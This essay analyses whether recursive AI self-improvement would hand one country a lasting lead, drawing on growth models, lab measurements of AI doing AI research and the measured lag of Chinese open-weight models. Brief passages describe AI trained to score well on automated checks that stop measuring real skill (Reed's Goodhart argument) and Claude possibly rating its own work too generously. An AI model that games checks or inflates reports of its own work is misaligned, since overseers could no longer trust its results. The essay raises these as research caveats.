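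Neither result deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research computing for most companies, so they used a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that research used a third as much computing as training at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The results would not change if the true ratio were different but constant, but they would if it changed over time. This would most affect the second model, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier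 experiments never changed.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a laboratory also uses the better algorithms to build a larger effective model, the experiments needed to improve that model grow proportionally, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson's argument is most convincing if small experiments can predict how large models will behave.

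Another finding suggests that computing power could limit self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods mostly help when more chips are available, progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than past rates suggest. But Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories have had little reason to look for methods that work on a fixed stock, because they have always expected to have more chips the next year. Automated researchers with no new chips might look for such methods and find them.

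If computing power does limit the self-improvement loop, a leader's advantage would grow more slowly, but the limit would not help a follower with fewer chips. The gap would depend more on who has the chips, and Anthropic bases its forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead on this mechanism.

### How short one trip round the loop can be

A laboratory has to design, train and test each new AI system before that system can speed up research, a delay the simple model leaves out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, calls the length of one cycle of self-improvement the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than earlier models suggested.

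A singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement, so the time per round must shrink toward zero fast enough for the total to be finite. If successive rounds take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years, and a singularity can happen even if each round adds only a fixed amount. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity, even if each round brings an enormous improvement.

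Generation times seem very unlikely to reach zero. Improving the instructions around an existing model can take seconds, but finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains unless the slower loops kept up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes a plausible path in four phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth continues at a steady but much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off near a limit that might be well below the best possible intelligence.

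This makes a true singularity less likely but does little to weaken the race argument, because a decisive lead does not have to be infinite. The steady tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues suppose would put a rival years behind. The number of generations a rival is behind equals the leader's lead time divided by the generation time. If a new generation takes three months, a rival six months behind is two generations behind, and if each generation is ten times as good as the last, the leader's AI is a hundred times better. If a generation takes a year, the same rival is only half a generation behind.

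The paper also implies that measuring returns today cannot settle whether an explosion will continue, because that depends on how returns behave at levels of *A* that no one has reached. Returns above 1 today are only modest evidence that an explosion is under way, and returns below 1 do not rule one out. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if an AI never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses, even if it still lacked abilities that METR does not test, such as learning from a few examples.

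### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The models so far assume that AI does all the research, or ask whether it soon could. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that would continue with no growth in staff or chips, and their condition for it is a product of three terms:

*(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software) > 1*

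The first term is the *r* of the simple model. The other two describe how much each software improvement increases research effort. If AI did all the research and effort rose in proportion to software quality, the last two terms would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be that *r* exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term to 1, because software efficiency, staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. They have no direct measurement of the second term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Software that is 2.7 times as efficient would have to bring 2.7 times as much research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point on the index.

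They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, software 2.7 times as efficient brings only about 1.8 times as much research effort, and progress would slow if the number of staff and chips stopped growing.

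Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point. Speeding up engineers also raises total research effort proportionally less, since experiments need chips as well as people. Both corrections push the estimate further below 15%.

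Averaging over 16 points, by contrast, could understate the recent figure, since it hides when the gains came. If engineers had gained nothing over the first eight points and everything over the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure is probably rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is decent evidence that the loop has not sustained itself since early 2025, but weak evidence about the coming year. Better evidence will have to come from the laboratories' own records of how much research AI does.

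Their analysis also suggests that an acceleration could start and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its own results quickly, as when it makes a program run faster, and least where checking is slow, as with new designs for whole models.

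AI might also accelerate only in a narrow set of skills. To improve its own software, an AI needs to be good at programming and optimisation, but it can lack most of the skills needed in a hospital or shipyard. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow ones in messier fields. The race argument usually depends on broad acceleration, because Aschenbrenner's automated scientists have to design weapons and run factories.

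A broad acceleration could also come through money, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. The revenue depends on adoption, so a country whose firms buy a lot of AI gives its laboratories more to spend. At present, investors finance much of the laboratories' spending based on their expectations, so it depends less on revenue. It would depend more on revenue if investors lost patience. Local politics can also interrupt this loop. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

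### Whether self-improvement itself needs diffusion

Diffusion theorists have usually argued about what happens once capable AI exists, without disputing the second premise. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) uses diffusion to dispute it. Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but argues that this will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. In Reed's view, such an AI would have to learn most skills by using them, which it could do only if people had already put it to work throughout the economy.

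Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the internet contains descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code on public sites is the work itself. He compares training a model on text about running a company or negotiating a ceasefire to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He thinks most fields are where programming would be if the internet had never existed.

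The obvious answer to a data bottleneck is that better algorithms will learn from less data. Davidson argues this in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The article also compares AI with teenagers learning to drive, as the AI Futures Project did. Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement doesn't help where there is no relevant data. This goes too far, because some data exists for most skills, and people don't start new jobs from zero either. Reed's objection is stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how technicians keep a chip factory running.

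A second answer is that AI could make its own practice material. This already works in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An AI can invent thousands of problems, keep those whose solutions it can verify and train on them. Reed doubts that this method works where checking is hard. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the code that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming test. If automated checks go wrong that often even in programming, a laboratory cut off from the world could easily train its AI to score well on tests that no longer measure anything useful. His title refers to this effect through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

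He adds that some facts do not exist until people act. For example, nobody can simulate whether customers will buy a new product if the customers do not yet know. This is probably his best point about commerce, but it matters less to a military planner, who can learn a lot about a missile from physics.

Davidson's third answer is that an AI able to teach itself law, computer games and drug discovery from digital material would have found a general way of learning, which might then need only a little real-world data to work in other fields. Reed objects that researchers could not recognise a good general learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Davidson also expects companies to make up for the shortage by buying outside data, on which they already spend billions of dollars a year. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for several leading laboratories,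 told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits the work, and that rushing it would produce "slop".

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, made an older version of this objection. It argued that research depends on poking around in data and following hunches, and that laboratories would be unlikely to hand billions of dollars of scarce computing to automated researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share is probably still small, but laboratories have been more willing to give computing to agents than Interconnects expected. The article's point about the importance of data has held up better, though researchers still disagree about it. Some think most progress in algorithms has been progress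 in data, while Ho and colleagues estimated that most of it came from getting more out of the same data.

Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Davidson's side thinks the world could start to change within months of automated research, while the sceptics expect it to take perhaps five or 20 years longer. That difference matters a lot for the race, because a five-year delay would give a follower time to build chips, train engineers and copy methods. If useful data comes from real use, the delay would also help the country that had put AI into the most factories and clinics, provided they shared their data with its AI laboratories.

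Reed's argument leaves one gap that matters to governments. Hacking is largely programming, and an AI can check for itself whether an attack on a test system worked, so its hacking skill could improve rapidly inside a data centre with little outside data. Hacking is also the military use that depends least on factories and trained users. A narrow acceleration could therefore make an AI very good at hacking even if it still couldn't manage a company. Reed invites readers to discount his conclusions considerably, since he would like them to be true.

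### A lead against wider adoption

None of these models compares a country that has better AI with one that uses its AI more widely. The following example does so, with invented numbers and an equation made up for the purpose. Suppose that a country's power from AI is

*P = s × A^b*

Here *s* is the share of a state's economy or armed forces that uses AI, and *A* is the quality of its best AI. The exponent *b* measures how much of a gain in quality turns into power. If *b* is 1, doubling *A* doubles power. Diffusion theorists in effect argue that *b* is low, because slow approvals, untrained staff and old machinery keep most of the gain from turning into power. If *b* is 0.25, *A* has to grow 16-fold to double power.

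Let *A* double every *d* months, and let the leader be *L* months ahead. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/d) times as good as the follower's, which makes it worth 2^(bL/d) times as much power. The follower draws level if its advantage in adoption is at least that large, which means that the lead must be no longer than

*L = (d/b) × log₂(follower's s ÷ leader's s)*

Suppose the follower uses AI in 60% of its economy and the leader in 20%. The follower's threefold advantage in adoption is about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3). The table shows the longest lead this advantage can make up for.

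| Doubling time *d* | If *b* = 1 | If *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months | 76 months |
| 4 months | 6.3 months | 25 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 6.3 months |

If AI quality doubles every four months, a leader 12 months ahead would have AI eight times as good as the follower's. Against a follower with three times the adoption, the leader would be well ahead if *b* were 1. If *b* were 0.25, the follower would be ahead, and would remain slightly ahead even if the leader's margin were 24 months. Someone who accepts Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead can therefore agree with Ding that adoption would decide the contest, if they also think that power rises slowly with AI quality.

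Self-improvement matters because it shrinks *d*. As *d* approaches zero, so does the longest lead that wider adoption can offset. Once *d* is small enough, a head start of a few weeks outweighs a rival's wider adoption. Adoption also can't exceed 100%, while software can keep improving until it nears its own limits. If the leader uses AI in 20% of its economy, a rival can have at most five times its adoption. With *b* at 1, the leader beats even that rival once its AI is ahead by two and a third doublings.

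The formula contains the ratio *d/b*, so the dispute between the two theories depends on whether *d* or *b* falls faster. If research becomes ten times as fast but each gain in quality adds only a tenth as much to power, the follower's position is unchanged. There are good reasons to expect *b* to fall as AI improves. In the study of GitHub developers, for example, human checking held back releases. If one step cannot speed up at all, *b* eventually approaches zero and further improvements in AI add almost nothing to power. But AI that could also do the checking, train the staff and design the new machines would keep *b* high.

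The example leaves out several links between the terms. If Reed is right that AI learns from use, wider adoption would also speed up the follower's research and shorten the lead. A leader could raise its own *s* by ordering its agencies to adopt AI, or by letting the AI manage the change. One equation also cannot describe every kind of power. In hacking, a state may need only a few teams and a lot of computing power, so the follower's wider use of AI in factories and clinics would not help offset the leader's better model.

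## What AI laboratories measure about AI doing AI research

A few companies hold nearly all the evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of it in 2026. In November METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Some of these figures describe how much research work AI does, which bears on premise 1 of the race argument, and others describe how fast the models improve, which bears on premise 2. AI's share of the work has risen far more than the pace of progress.

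### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at this level. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

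Anthropic compiled the index from Slack and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Written records leave out much of the supervision that happens in conversation, and Claude may rate Claude too generously. The 26% figure is therefore uncertain, but these problems are less likely to explain a rise from almost nothing in six months, unless staff habits or the way the models rate also changed. The figure also measures something different from the claim in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, because an AI can write nearly all the code for a project that a person planned and directed.

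OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the count.

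OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. The word "intern" fits these results, but they are weaker support for the claim about tasks lasting a few days, since agents often needed help with tasks of a day or less.

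In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures are hard to reconcile with that reading. In its second *Research acceleration* report, with data up to October, the company estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. But researchers choose what to delegate. If they learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, success would rise even without better models, and if they delegated harder tasks as the models improved, the figures would understate the gain.

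The averages also don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's estimates with others from the same report that are cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of research work | Estimated success of agents working alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
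| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and reporting. They still struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgement, and their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. In August, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text OpenAI's research agents produced.

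### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 60 to write code, 15 to analyse results and 25 to decide what to test and check the work. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, those 75 hours shrink to 7.5. The project then takes 32.5 hours, so research goes about three times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, which is three quarters of the original work, the project would still take people 25 hours, so research could go at most four times as fast.

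According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

The same arithmetic shows that Anthropic's index is a poor guide to speed. If the 26% that Claude leads is a share of the original working hours, and the only change is that Claude now does that part instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the next 64% and left the last 10% alone, research would go 2.4 times as fast, which is also consistent with the index.

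AI progress also depends on experiments, not only on labour. If the two mattered equally and the supply of chips stayed fixed, the usual formula implies that the speed of progress would rise with the square root of labour, so a 2.4-fold gain in labour would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output in the second quarter of 2026, which counts against a strict bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own view, asked what the rise implies for the speed of research. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means either that AI sped up the other work too, or that engineers now put less thought into each piece of code. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, given the gap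 between code and releases on GitHub. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

Figures from staff surveys are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) had already treated the company's staff survey as weak evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

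OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that gives up 40% of its people maintains its output if the agents make everyone left about 1.7 times as productive. If the agents made them 12 times as productive, the team should be willing to give up more than 90%. The two surveys covered different companies, and a researcher who lost the newest agents might still have older ones. Even so, the gap suggests that people who report a twelvefold gain are thinking of the tasks AI speeds up most.

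### How much faster the models are improving

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have stayed below a doubling. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to the newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

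The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

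METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

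METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. That is less than a doubling, so METR's headline conflicts less than it appears to with Anthropic's denial that AI has doubled the pace.

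The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on how the analyst divides the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates from the spring, in which growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend started at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started one model later, at Opus 4.6. With only a few models after the break, one strong model can dominate the result. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

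The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. METR's higher figure depends on unreleased models that Anthropic trained between the summer and October. Nobody outside can test those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's lead is knowing how to use AI in research, which a rival could copy without stealing a model.

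METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. This finding matters most to the second premise but is the hardest for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

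*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. That is three times as many as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, but the speed-up is perhaps twofold rather than the tenfold they supposed. Anthropic's agents were not world-class researchers like the ones in that example, and they shared a limited stock of chips, so the number of agents is a poor predictor of the pace of research.

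### Checkable tasks and open questions

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a program or test can check whether the AI succeeded. Agents have beaten human experts at several such research tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model. Much research has no such test, because someone has to choose what to try and recognise when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as conference reviewers would. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had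 six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the original authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. A second test on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

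Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", so the result fits their known views. However, they released the reviews, and their group had collected predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered were too pessimistic about the engineering, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Laboratories now have stronger models, including the unreleased ones METR saw.

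A more serious uncertainty is how much frontier AI depends on open-ended research and how much on improving measurable targets step by step. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If a laboratory can make much of its progress by raising scores on clear tests, agents that cannot write a good conference paper might still speed up its work enormously.

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of AI autonomy, but they have become least informative in 2026, when a change of pace would matter most. Globaia's summary of METR's series shows a rise from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. METR treats anything above 16 hours as less reliable because its suite has too few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more after an expansion in January. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend its fitted curve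 past them, and one or two lucky results can move the estimate by hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. This horizon is much shorter and is a better guide to how much work a laboratory can hand over without checking. Neither horizon covers open-ended research, so a model that scores well on both can still give up on a good idea after five hours.

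### Results that would favour each side

Doubling the pace of progress makes a lead somewhat more valuable. A rival six months behind would be missing a year of progress at the old rate, but that lead is far too small to last if an economy takes ten years to adopt a technology. With a tenfold speed-up, the rival would be missing five years of progress at the old rate.

The most useful evidence would be repeated measurements by METR or another outsider. If the speed-up due to AI rose from about twofold to fourfold and then eightfold over successive generations of models, with no extra growth in chips or staff, AI would be accelerating its own development. If the speed-up doubled every year from now on, it would pass tenfold in early 2029. The newsletter thezvi suggests, using what it calls a naive extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. One doubling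 is too little data to support either forecast. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

If Claude instead came to lead 80% of Anthropic's research work while the pace of research stayed near twice its old level, the remaining steps, whether human judgement or the supply of chips, would be limiting that pace. The second premise would then fail in the form that the race argument needs. Continued rejections in shadow evaluations of much stronger models would be weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since laboratories may not need that kind of research.

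Even a tenfold speed-up in the laboratory would not defeat the diffusion argument unless AI also did much of the work of adoption. OpenAI's September report offers slight evidence that it can. Researchers there now take fewer technical problems to human experts because agents are good at troubleshooting the company's own systems. Several teams that used to hold office hours reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Ding thinks a shortage of this kind of technical help limits the spread of a general-purpose technology. But OpenAI's researchers are unusually skilled users, and a stronger test would be whether agents can provide the same help to a hospital or a parts supplier with few engineers.

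## How far followers lag behind the leader in AI

Faster research in American laboratories brings lasting dominance only if rivals fail to keep up (premise 4 of the race argument) and the lead then holds (premise 5). Several organisations have measured how far behind the rivals are. Most of them test *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The strongest come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. The guide is rough because, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seem to have begun keeping their best models to themselves.

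### The measured lags

Epoch AI calculates lags from its Capabilities Index and publishes newer figures for particular skills in its research collection *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

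| Measured by | Follower | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
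| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's later hacking figure is at the top of AISI's new range, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

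American companies have built every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023. That lead has lasted almost as long as the American atomic monopoly did, but rivals have matched each advance within months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to build its own atomic bomb.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they contain no active defenders.

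### How to calculate a lag

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

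Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for each day and averages the results. It takes the best open model available that day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This rule favours the follower, because Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test results and counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

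All these figures are backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimates a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, matched American models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months older on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. But scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need nearly nine months from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to equal it. This estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from past progress, and scaling01 gives a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

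A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, however far the leader jumps. If a follower is five months behind when the leader releases a model a hundred times better, the lag is still five months the next day, because the follower still matches the model the leader had five months ago. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a mild example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of test scores, equalling a model only 3.4 months older, but the leading model had already reached 60. Published lags would therefore be slow to show the start of an intelligence explosion.

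### Why equal scores can hide a gap

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models that were eight months old. Both figures could be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, which is too close to the maximum to show differences between strong models. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

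Companies can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. According to the post, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside companies that may serve degraded versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers. It also chose its tests before it saw the results. But it is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and outsiders can't check its unpublished tests.

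The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of index as on the choice of tests. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after K3's release that China had caught up. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

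K3 did worse in a joint British and American test of writing code to exploit security flaws. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that K3's overall hacking score is less certain than other models' because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks. Moonshot may well have caught up in some kinds of commercial coding while remaining months behind in hacking.

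### What keeps followers close

Chinese laboratories stay close to the leader with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A tenfold gap equals about two years of recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips, so these laboratories would be about two years behind if computing power alone determined progress. Chinese models as a group are well under a year behind, so other factors must make up much of the difference.

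Knowing what works helps followers catch up. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. These exchanges also help American laboratories, which can copy openly published Chinese methods and hire Chinese researchers, most of whom stay after moving to American institutions.

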